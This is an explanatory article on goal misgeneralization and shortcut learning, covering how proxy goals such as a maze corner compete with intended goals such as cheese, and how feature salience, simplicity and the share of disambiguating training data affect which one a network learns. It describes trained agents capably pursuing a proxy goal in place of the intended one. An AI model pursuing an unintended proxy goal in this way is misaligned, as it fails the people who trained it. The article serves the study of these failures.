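# How the salience and simplicity of a proxy affect the amount of disambiguating training data needed

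## What is a proxy goal, and what data tells it apart from the intended one?

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network scores well on a large set of examples. Two different rules may score equally well, because the property the designer cares about nearly always appears together with some other property in the examples. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the system to pursue, and a *proxy goal* is a different goal that coincides with it in most or all of training. During training, a system that has learned the proxy looks just like one that has learned the intended goal, and the two behave differently only in situations where the goals call for different actions.

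Designers can deliberately include situations in the training data that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Researchers have used image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models to study how many of these situations a system needs and whether that number depends on how easy the proxy is to notice.

### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

In one game, a simulated mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly every training maze, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" almost always earn the same reward. The game comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) and is based on a maze in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), where the cheese was in the upper right corner instead.

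The mouse learns by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for tasks that involve a series of decisions. In the vocabulary of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent (the mouse) acts in an environment (the maze). At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and occasionally it receives a reward, which is a number, here +1 for reaching the cheese. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns its observations into actions, and training changes the policy to raise the agent's expected total reward. This total usually includes a discount, which shrinks a reward slightly for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen, so a mouse that wanders loses some reward even if it eventually reaches the cheese.

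One particular maze, with its walls, starting square and cheese, is a *level*. A program builds each level from random choices, a technique known as procedural generation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of sixteen procedurally generated games, to test whether agents learn a skill or merely memorise levels. Agents often memorised, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their results on old levels and on new ones. Langosco and colleagues adapted their mazes from this suite. Training on many different mazes teaches the mouse to find its way through any maze, but if the cheese is always in the corner, it doesn't teach the mouse whether to go to the cheese or to the corner.

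Results also depend on chance. A *training seed* is the starting number for the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial values, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end in different policies. Murphy warns that reinforcement-learning experiments vary a great deal for this reason, so careful experimenters repeat each run with several seeds. (The term has a second use. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024), for instance, "training seeds" are the numbers that fix which levels the program builds.)

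Some of the evidence about proxies comes from classifiers, which are simpler than a learner that has to cross a maze. A *classifier* receives an input, such as a photograph, and gives it a label, and training compares that label with the right one. The *intended feature* is the property of the input that determines the right label, and it corresponds to the cheese in the maze. A *proxy feature* corresponds to the corner. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of photographs of land birds and water birds, where a classifier can score well by looking for water in the background and ignoring the bird.

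### When the cheese moves

Suppose that after training, someone puts the cheese in the middle of the maze. The mouse might run to the cheese, get stuck against a wall, or navigate the maze without a wrong turn and stop in the empty corner. The last outcome is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the mouse can still navigate well but pursues the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning as a case where an agent gets low reward in an environment that differs from training because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one that trained it. They compare two explanations of the agent's path. The first, p_agt, is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal would take that path, averaged over many possible goals. The second, p_dev, is the same average over many possible fixed rules that have no goal behind them.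 A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its paths. On a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a policy that went to where the goal used to be, the same as for a policy that found the goal wherever it was. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting square moved. They concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

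*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to reinforcement learning and adds a condition. It provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Goal misgeneralization then requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new situation but behave there in a way that fits some other goal instead. If a mouse could not learn to reach cheese in the middle of the maze even with some tuning, that would be a failure of capability. The definition is about behaviour and does not require the model to have a desire or an inner representation of a goal.

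Their example shows why the distinction matters. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck and scored about zero. When the bot visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected so many penalties that its score was negative.

The reward in these cases was correct throughout, so our mouse never got a reward for reaching an empty corner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a separate problem, goal misspecification, in which the reward is a poor stand-in for what the designer wants.

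### Mazes that separate the two goals

If a mouse is meant to seek cheese but has learned to seek the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner cannot correct it, because the mouse still collects full reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalise this. V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and W(π, θ) is its expected reward under the proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximises W there also maximises V. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that maximises W falls short of the best possible V by more than a constant C, which may be zero.

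Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, but not always. If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner collects it on the way and loses no reward. The definition requires only that *some* proxy-optimal policy lose reward. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one passes the cheese, the maze counts as distinguishing, but a mouse that takes the route past the cheese gets no correction from it.

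In any kind of training, a *disambiguating example* is a case in which following the proxy gives a worse result than following the intended goal. The *disambiguating fraction*, α, is the share of training cases that are disambiguating. At α = 0.01, one maze in a hundred has its cheese in a place where following the proxy gives a worse result.

Every maze has both a corner and a cheese, so a single maze that separates them shows that reaching the corner without the cheese earns no reward and that reaching the cheese outside the corner does. Training data for classifiers and language models may show only one of these. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained a language model on some prompts in which the proxy feature appeared alone, and kept the prompts in which the intended feature appeared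 alone for testing. A model can learn from such data not to rely on the proxy without learning what to rely on instead.

A short calculation by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows why a small α is dangerous. With rewards scaled so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing in the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average training score is therefore at most α below the best possible, so at α = 0.01 the mouse could gain at most 0.01 by attending to the cheese. Real training never finds the exact best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at corner-seeking. In deployment, where a share β of mazes are distinguishing, that policy then falls short of the best by more than βC.

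The theorem proves that goal misgeneralization is possible, but it does not predict which of the permitted policies a network will learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave the network's inductive biases out of it, so the bound is the same whether the proxy is a corner, a dish or a faint scratch on the wall. Yet the share of disambiguating training data that their ordinarily trained agents needed differed about tenfold across maze games.

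The *threshold fraction*, α\*, is the smallest α at which a given learner reliably adopts the intended goal across training seeds. Another network, or the same network after longer training, may have a different α\*. Experiments can only place α\* between one tested share and the next, and sometimes they can't do even that. In the game CoinRun, the coin normally lay at the right-hand end of every level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it in 2% of the levels, most of the misbehaviour went away, but they tried no smaller share.

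For a fixed learner and training setup, α\* depends on how easily the learner detects the proxy and how easily it detects the intended feature. Painting the corner bright red, for example, might raise α\* from one distinguishing maze in a hundred to one in ten. Shrinking the cheese to a single pale pixel might also raise it, even if the corner stays the same. Cruz and colleagues report that their language model needed more evidence against the proxy when the intended feature was harder to detect, as one would guess. It is much less obvious how steeply α\* changes, or whether the relationship has the same shape for a mouse in a maze.

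### Predictivity, salience, simplicity

"Easier" is a slippery word here, and people use it for at least three things.

*Predictivity* is how often a feature gives the right answer on the training data. *Salience* is how easily a given learner detects the feature in its input. Cruz and colleagues call it extractability, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues call it availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). *Relative salience* is how salient the intended feature is compared with the proxy.

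A classifier might be trained to sort pictures into two classes. Each picture contains a large patch of colour, red for one class and blue for the other, but the patch is the wrong colour one time in ten. Each also contains a small outline, a circle for one class and a square for the other, which is never wrong. The outline has a predictivity of 1 and the patch 0.9, so a learner that chose features by reliability alone would use the outline and ignore the patch. Real networks often don't do this. Hermann and colleagues made pictures with two coloured objects of different sizes and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on them. It relied on the larger object more than a statistically ideal classifier would, even when that object was less reliable.

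Because the outline is always right, the disambiguating pictures are exactly those with a wrong patch, so α is 0.1 and the patch's predictivity is 1 − α. Adding disambiguating examples lowers the patch's predictivity, but the patch stays as large and as red as before. The threshold α\* is therefore the gap in predictivity needed to outweigh a given gap in salience.

Measurements of a proxy's availability can also pick up its correlation with the right label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a proxy's measured availability rose when the experimenters raised that correlation, although availability is supposed to be the part that correlation does not explain. Isolating the effect of salience requires changing the proxy's size or contrast while keeping constant how often it is right.

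*Simplicity* is a property of the rule that connects a feature to the answer. A rule is simpler when a given learner, once it has the input, needs a shorter description of it. Marty and colleagues measure this as *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the rule under a stated code. Their classifier has to decide whether a handwritten digit is small or large. The rule based on the digit's colour is short but not very reliable, while the rule based on its shape is longer and better. They also put a watermark at the edge of each picture, taken from a bank of patterns. Even if each pattern is easy to see, the learner must memorise what every one of them means, so a bigger bank makes a longer rule. By contrast, a faint dot that always marks the same class has about the shortest rule possible, but may still be very hard to find.

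A rule's description length depends on the learner as well as the rule, because a learning algorithm's built-in knowledge of the task can shorten the description of some rules. When several rules fit the data, neural networks tend to settle on simple ones, which is known as *simplicity bias*. Salience and simplicity are easy to confuse partly because both can be measured by description length. Cruz and colleagues score how detectable a feature is by the number of bits needed to transmit whether it is present in each input.

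### Is the proxy usually the easier one?

It need not be. Langosco and colleagues expected that it often would be, and in 2022 they gave their reasons as a hypothesis. They start from two conditions that they consider necessary for goal misgeneralization and not sufficient. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and there must be a proxy that goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it later. Whether the agent then learns the proxy depends mostly, they argue, on its *inductive biases*, its built-in leanings among rules that fit the data. They expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal because a proxy may

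- use features that are simpler, or that the network's inductive biases favour;
- be denser, which is to say that it pays off more often along the way.

They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced creatures more concerned with food and love. They also give an example of density from one of their games, in which an agent earned reward only for opening chests and needed a key for each. It learned to go out of its way for every key, including keys it had no use for, and they suggest one reason may be that keys were a less sparse target than chests. Density can't explain the mouse, though, because the corner and the cheese each give reward once per episode. If the corner is easier to learn, the features must be the reason.

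The experiments of 2022 did not test the hypothesis, since none of them varied how easily the agent could detect a proxy. A selection effect is also a concern, because a proxy that is harder to learn than the intended goal produces no failure and so goes unnoticed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing the hypothesis. They trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a particular colour and shape from mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Some features of the training object influenced the agents' later choices more than others did, and they call those features salient. But they infer salience from the same choices it is supposed to explain, so the result leaves open whether those features have more influence because they are easier to detect.

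## What makes one feature easier for a network to pick up than another?

The cleanest tests of salience use classifiers and synthetic data, where the experimenter controls everything in the input.

### Two hidden numbers in a hundred-dimensional input

Hermann and colleagues wrote a program that generates such data to specification. For each example it picks a label, +1 or −1, and draws two hidden numbers, z_p for the proxy and z_i for the intended feature. Each number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, and its sign predicts the label. A larger μ moves the two distributions apart, which makes the prediction more reliable. The sign matches the label 90% of the time when μ = 1.28 and 85% of the time when μ = 1.04. The two numbers also have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so their signs tend to be wrong on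 the same examples.

The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. Its input x is a list of 100 numbers, which the program builds by adding two patterns:

x = a_p z_p w_p + a_i z_i w_i

Here w_p and w_i are random directions of length 1, and a_p and a_i are the *amplifications*. Doubling a_p makes the proxy's pattern vary twice as widely in the input but doesn't change its predictivity. In a photograph, a feature has higher amplification when it covers more pixels or has stronger contrast.

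The program can also make a feature harder to recover by *nesting* it, which means passing its pattern through a stack of random network layers before adding it to the input. The input still contains the information, but the learner has to undo more scrambling to recover it.

Neither feature is perfect, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how far a trained network departs from the ideal. They test it on n = 900 points that cover the combinations of z_p and z_i in an even grid, so the two features disagree on half of them, and compute

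reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_p)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_i)| )

where ŷ is the network's decision, coded as 0 or 1. A network that always follows the proxy gets 450 for the first sum and 0 for the second, so its reliance is 1. A network that always follows the intended feature gets −1. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the ideal classifier, which they find by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for drawing the best straight boundary between two bell-shaped clouds.

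One study trained fully connected networks, with eight layers of 128 units, on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. When each feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time, the networks preferred the one that was amplified more. When the proxy was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less reliable than the other feature, and in one example the shortcut bias was 0.53.

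The kind of network matters too. When the proxy was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the intended feature, the bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with a nonlinear *activation function*, which each unit applies to its total input. The common ReLU function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation function, were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a clear bias. In a smaller experiment with three runs, the two features were equally amplified but nested to different depths, and the networks preferred the less deeply nested one.

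### The larger object wins

Hermann and colleagues used the same latent variables, z_p and z_i, to generate images in which ResNet-18 was biased towards the larger of two coloured objects. Each image had a circle and a square at random positions, with z_p setting the circle's colour and z_i the square's. As the circle's size increased from 400 pixels to as much as five times that, the bias towards it rose. In the images where the square was more predictive of the label, the circle was four times the square's size.

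Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, took ten features (three shapes, three textures and four colours) and made a class out of each of the 45 possible pairs. They trained ResNet-18 on five classes at a time, then tested it on images that combined features from different classes, such as the plus sign from one and the blue circle from another, to see which feature it preferred. Preference increased with the number of pixels a feature covered. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed, and at equal size they found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture. The preference for a colour weakened when it varied from image to image or was moved closer to another feature's colour.

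Size may also partly explain why classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection rely on texture where people rely on shape. In the usual test images, the texture fills the whole picture and the shape only part of it. Wolff and Wolff got shape-based answers 21% of the time on the original images, 66% after masking the background, and 88% after also shrinking the object by half. They used the same trained classifier throughout, so these figures measure what it responds to, which may differ from what a network learns easily.

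Hermann and colleagues ran a test with photographs of birds in which they also changed the training images. They kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how reliably the background matched it. The networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. They relied on it less when the researchers enlarged the bird, deleted patches of background, removed the background's colour or fine detail, or covered it with noise. This fits the idea that the background's advantage comes from its size and clarity, although a real background differs from a bird in many other ways.

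### What the kernel theory predicts

Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the *neural tangent kernel*, a function of two inputs that measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In an extremely wide network, this function hardly changes during training, which makes training predictable. The kernel breaks the network's possible outputs into separate patterns, each with a number called an eigenvalue. The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster, and its errors along patterns with small eigenvalues may last a long time.

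For a two-layer network, they calculated how sensitive the learned predictions are to a rescaling of each feature. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal, whatever the amplifications. In a ReLU network, the proxy has the greater influence when

a_p μ_p > a_i μ_i

The rule puts availability and predictivity on one scale, since a is the amplification and μ rises with how often the feature is right. If two features are equally predictive, the network relies more on the one with greater amplification. If the proxy is right 85% of the time and the intended feature 90%, the proxy needs about 1.24 times the intended feature's amplification (1.28/1.04) to match it. A proxy that is right only 60% of the time has a μ of 0.25 and would need about five times the amplification.

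These numbers indicate the direction of the bias, but they are unreliable for predicting how strongly a real network will prefer the proxy. The derivation assumes a very wide network and tight clusters of data, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Even with these simplifications, the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative.

The kernel account also applies to rare examples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* treats the training data as clusters that are large where the proxy holds and small where it fails. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so a linear network learns the proxy first. Making the proxy physically larger has a similar effect. When experimenters enlarged a patch on handwritten digits from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, its measured availability rose.

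The same analysis gives each cluster's weight after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles and have length 1, a cluster with share π of the data gets a weight of π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the variance within clusters. For clusters holding 45% and 5% of the data, the weights are about 0.47 and 0.09 when the variance is 0.5, and about 0.98 and 0.83 when it is 0.01. A few disambiguating examples therefore have much more influence when the examples in each cluster closely resemble one another. However, a cluster whose centre is close to the origin can have a small eigenvalue and still get a large weight, so the feature a network learns fastest may not be the one that dominates after training.

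### A linear model can prefer the proxy too

The finding that linear models are nearly unbiased depends on the setup. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a linear model 300 input numbers. The first was a proxy, multiplied by 10, that was right 90% of the time. The second was the label itself, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. On test data where the proxy was right only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, even though the second input always gave the correct label.

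They trace this to their model's loss function, cross-entropy, which is the usual loss for classifiers and keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. On data that a straight boundary can separate, this drives a linear model towards the *max-margin* solution, the one with the smallest weights that still puts every example on the correct side by at least a fixed amount, say 1. Because the proxy is ten times larger in the input, it needs a weight of only 0.1, whereas the intended feature needs a weight of 1. The proxy gets about 100 of the 1,000 examples wrong, but the model can correct these errors by putting small weights on the noise. With hundreds of noise columns, it can find a combination that fits those examples and barely changes its output on the others.

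The training data contained about 10% disambiguating examples, and the model got all of them right by memorising them. This is a serious problem for any plan that only adds counter-evidence, because a model can get a perfect training score without using the evidence as intended.

Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that push all examples towards the same margin. They prove that a linear model with exactly equal margins uses only the perfect feature, provided it has more examples than input dimensions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* argues that margins are not the whole cause. It finds that a linear network trained on squared error, which doesn't reward ever larger margins, still favours the proxy if the examples within each cluster vary enough.

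### A straight cut against a stack of slabs

Amplification changes how large a feature is in the input. It is also possible to keep features similar in size and vary the rule that connects them to the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, did this with features that are single numbers. (This is a different group from the Shah and colleagues who defined goal misgeneralization.)

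Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. On a *linear* feature, the positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and the negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one piece, a cut at zero, separates them. On a *k-slab* feature, the number line has k separate stretches that alternate between the classes. A 5-slab feature might run negative, positive, negative, positive, negative, which takes four pieces to separate.

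Each example in their main dataset has 50 numbers, one linear feature and 49 features of the 5-slab kind, and any one of them predicts the label perfectly. A random rotation mixes the numbers before the network receives them. To find out which features a trained network uses, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once made no difference. The networks were able to learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples when the linear feature was deleted. In another test, a wide network used the one linear feature and ignored 249 slab features.

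Another experiment used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart 95.4% of the time without it.

Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less reliable. Shah and colleagues gave 10% of the examples random values near zero on the linear feature, so the best single threshold on it was 95% accurate, and paired it with 7-slab features that were always right. Fully connected networks of six sizes relied only on the linear feature and got about 95% on new data, although using the slabs would have given 100%.

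### Large in the input, or simple as a rule?

The background of a photograph is often both large and easy to classify by, so natural images seldom show which of these two properties matters. Synthetic experiments can test them separately. Hermann and colleagues use two hidden numbers that follow the same rule (a positive number means class +1) but differ in amplification, and the network relies more on the amplified one. Shah and colleagues use features that need different rules, and the network relies more on the one with the simpler rule.

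A network can favor a small feature with a simple rule over a large one with a complicated rule. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a small case with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many columns of noise, a network with one hidden layer trained by ordinary gradient descent ends up with almost all its useful weight on the linear feature. They report that this holds even when the gap between the classes is much smaller on the linear feature than on the slab feature. The theorem doesn't give the size at which the network would favor the slab feature instead.

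The distinction between detecting a feature and applying a rule to it is also not sharp. In the 5-slab case, detection is easy and the rule is complicated if the feature is a position on the number line, but detection is hard and the rule is trivial if the feature is "lies in a positive slab". Nesting raises the same problem, because recovering a deeply nested feature takes a complicated calculation. A network learns the whole mapping from input to label, and nothing in its training separates detection from the rule. The distinction is still useful to an experimenter who wants to change one without the other.

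These experiments all measure preference at a fixed predictivity, and none adds disambiguating examples until the preference reverses, so they don't measure α\*. Two of them give a lower limit on α\*, each for one setup. In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, the linear feature was wrong for 5% of the examples and the networks still used it, so α\* was above 0.05. In Puli and colleagues' linear model, α\* was above about 0.1. Hermann and colleagues varied the proxy's predictivity over a range, but a high score in their experiments can't be read as a value of α\*, because their intended feature was wrong 10% of the time and their score compares the network with an ideal classifier that also uses the proxy a little.

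### The optimizer, the noise and the order of learning

Networks trained on the same data can also prefer different features if the training method changes. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, the method developers most often use to train large models. In the paper's data, one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A straight vertical line separates most of the examples, but a bent line does better because it also uses the vertical position. Two-layer networks learned the straight line when trained with gradient descent and the bent line when trained with Adam.

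Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, so the weights on the strongest signal grow fastest and come to dominate. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slope, so weights on a weaker signal take steps of similar size. Vasudeva and colleagues prove this difference for a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of the slope. On six benchmark datasets with misleading proxies, networks trained with Adam also did better than those trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which uses small batches. Adam does not remove the problem, since the ResNet-18 that Hermann and colleagues trained with it on the circles and squares still favoured the larger object.

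Noise also influences which feature a network picks up, and its effect depends on where it enters. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to sort coloured handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), with a colour that matched the right answer 90% of the time. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias towards colour, though the noise carried no information about the label. Training on smaller batches, which makes each step noisier, reduced the bias.

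They also argue that colour comes first because networks pick up the features with the most variance early on. The difference between the colour groups accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the raw images, against 16.61% for the difference between low and high digits. Amplification fits this explanation, since multiplying a feature by a factor a multiplies its variance by a².

The order in which a network learns features can affect how strongly it represents each one later. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks trained to compute several features of their inputs still represented some more strongly than others after learning all of them, depending on each feature's complexity, how common it was in the data and when the network learned it. According to *Representation biases* (2025), training a network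 on the hard feature first narrows the gap between hard and easy features, but learning order doesn't explain all of it. How easily a network picks up a feature therefore depends partly on what it has already learned.

### Recent attempts to measure and define the bias

We can count the straight pieces in a rule that separates slabs, but not in a rule for recognising a bird. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature, and offered a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. More recent measures apply to large networks and score the whole function a network has learned.

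One measure of simplicity is how much the network's output wiggles between two inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, gradually blend one input into another, record the output along the way and fit it with a sum of standard curves, where curve 0 is flat, curve 1 is a straight line and higher-numbered curves wiggle more. The *effective degree* is the sum of each curve's number multiplied by the size of its coefficient. An output of 0.5 times curve 1 has an effective degree of 0.5, and adding 0.3 times curve 4 raises it to 1.7. A lower average over many pairs of inputs means a simpler function. Across 27 training configurations of ResNet-18, this average tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than the other measures they tried. Penalizing a high effective degree during training also improved generalization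 on several tasks.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, warn that measures based on how much the output changes cannot always distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs. The basic effective degree has this problem, since doubling every output doubles it, though Zhang and colleagues also define a version that divides by the total size of the coefficients. Chang and colleagues instead split images into coarse and fine detail, and divide the network's sensitivity to the coarse part by its sensitivity to the fine part. They tested this ratio on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after smoothing its activation function to strengthen its simplicity bias. In the ResNet-50 version, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure stayed near 0.31.

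These measures can rank two trained networks by simplicity, but not two features within one dataset, which is the comparison a designer worried about a particular proxy would need.

Li and colleagues define shortcuts by comparing features in pairs. A classifier that should separate low digits from high ones but uses colour makes two kinds of mistake. It gives different labels to two low digits of different colours, and the same label to a low digit and a high digit of the same colour. The definition scores both kinds of mistake and combines them into a shortcut bias, which is 1 for a classifier that uses only colour and 0 for one that uses only the digit. This describes a classifier's errors precisely, but only after the classifier has been trained. The definition is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that any classifier that gets some answers right and some wrong has at least one shortcut,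 and the classifier's own output will usually qualify as one.

The amount of training data can also change which feature a network prefers, even if the features and their predictivities stay the same. Marty and colleagues predict that a network trained on more examples will move from a simple proxy to a more complex feature once the gain in accuracy outweighs the added length of the rule.

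## How much more counter-evidence does a classifier need when the intended feature is harder to detect?

An experimenter can measure α\* directly by adding disambiguating examples until the classifier stops relying on the proxy, then repeat this with an intended feature that is harder to detect. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) did this with sequences of numbers in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) extended the method to English sentences and pretrained language models in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. In both studies, harder features generally needed more disambiguating examples, and for the hardest features these examples were sometimes too few even when they made up a third of the data.

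Both groups measure difficulty in bits, using a method called prequential description length.

### Paying for labels in bits

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same 1,000 pictures, but only Alice knows which ones contain a certain feature. She wants to send Bob the 1,000 yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible. If neither of them can predict the labels, each one takes one bit. If they share a model that predicts the labels, Alice can use short codes for likely labels and long codes for unlikely ones. A label with probability p under the model takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.014 bits at p = 0.99, 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 6.6 bits at p = 0.01.

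Bob can't train that model in advance, because he doesn't have the labels. The *prequential* or online code gets around this by training the model during the transmission. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe the procedure:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the model's design, its random starting values and the way to train it.
2. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price, which is log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
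3. Alice and Bob each train the model on that block. They get identical models because they started from the same place and followed the same steps.
4. Alice uses the model to send the next, larger block. They both retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, the sum covers all later examples, and p is the prediction of the latest model, which has seen only earlier blocks. Here is an invented example with two features, one that the model picks up from 100 labels and one that it learns slowly. For simplicity, the model gives the right label the same probability throughout a block.

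| Labels sent | Easy feature: probability of right label | Bits | Hard feature: probability of right label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.7 | 103 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.95 | 44 |
| Total | | 113 | | 347 |

By the end, the model predicts both features well, but the hard one has required three times as many bits. If the easy feature is the proxy and the hard one is the intended feature, their relative salience is 113/347, or about 0.33. A value above 1 would mean that the intended feature was easier to detect than the proxy.

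Final accuracy can miss this difference or even reverse it. Voita and Titov trained classifiers on the internal activations of ELMo, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For comparison, they also trained classifiers to predict a random tag assigned to each word in the vocabulary. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. The classifier could memorise the random tags, but only with a lot of data.

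The code can be short when a network learns quickly. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, encoded the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits in 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of the length needed without learning. The code can also be longer than one that uses no model, if a network trained on a small early block makes confident wrong predictions about the next block.

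Voita and Titov interpret the difference between the prequential length and the length that the fully trained model would achieve as the number of bits needed to describe the model itself. This argument was informal for years, until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gave a theorem in which the prequential regret, the extra bits used while learning, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters.

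### A 2 in the sequence, or something harder

Jha and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, to label sequences of ten numbers as 1 or 0. The numbers came from a vocabulary of 50,000. The intended feature was one of four properties, and the label was 1 exactly when the sequence had that property. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2. Test sequences used different numbers from the training sequences, so memorising particular pairs of numbers would not help.

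The table gives the description length of each intended feature in kilobits, as each group measured it on 200,000 training sequences.

| Intended feature | Example | Jha and colleagues | Lovering and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| First two numbers equal | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80 | 176 |
| First number equals last | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120 | 398 |
| Two neighbours equal anywhere | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250 | 242 |

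Lovering and colleagues measured about 0.4 kilobits for the proxy, so a 1 is about as easy to detect as a 2, and the other three features are hundreds of times harder. The two research groups disagree about which feature is hardest, although their classifiers were nearly the same. Some of the larger figures are also inflated. Sending 200,000 labels without any learning takes 200 kilobits, and Lovering and colleagues found that their networks overfitted the small early blocks. These measurements clearly separate easy features from hard ones but rank the hard ones less reliably.

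### Two kinds of counterexample

The training set began with 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. On these, the proxy and the intended feature always agree. Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of counterexample:

- *proxy-only* sequences, which contain a 2 but lack the intended feature, and have the label 0
- *intended-only* sequences, which have the intended feature but no 2, and have the label 1

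Both kinds are disambiguating examples, since a classifier that looks for a 2 gets them wrong. But they rule out different alternatives to the proxy rule. A classifier could also learn to answer 1 only when both features are present, or whenever at least one is.

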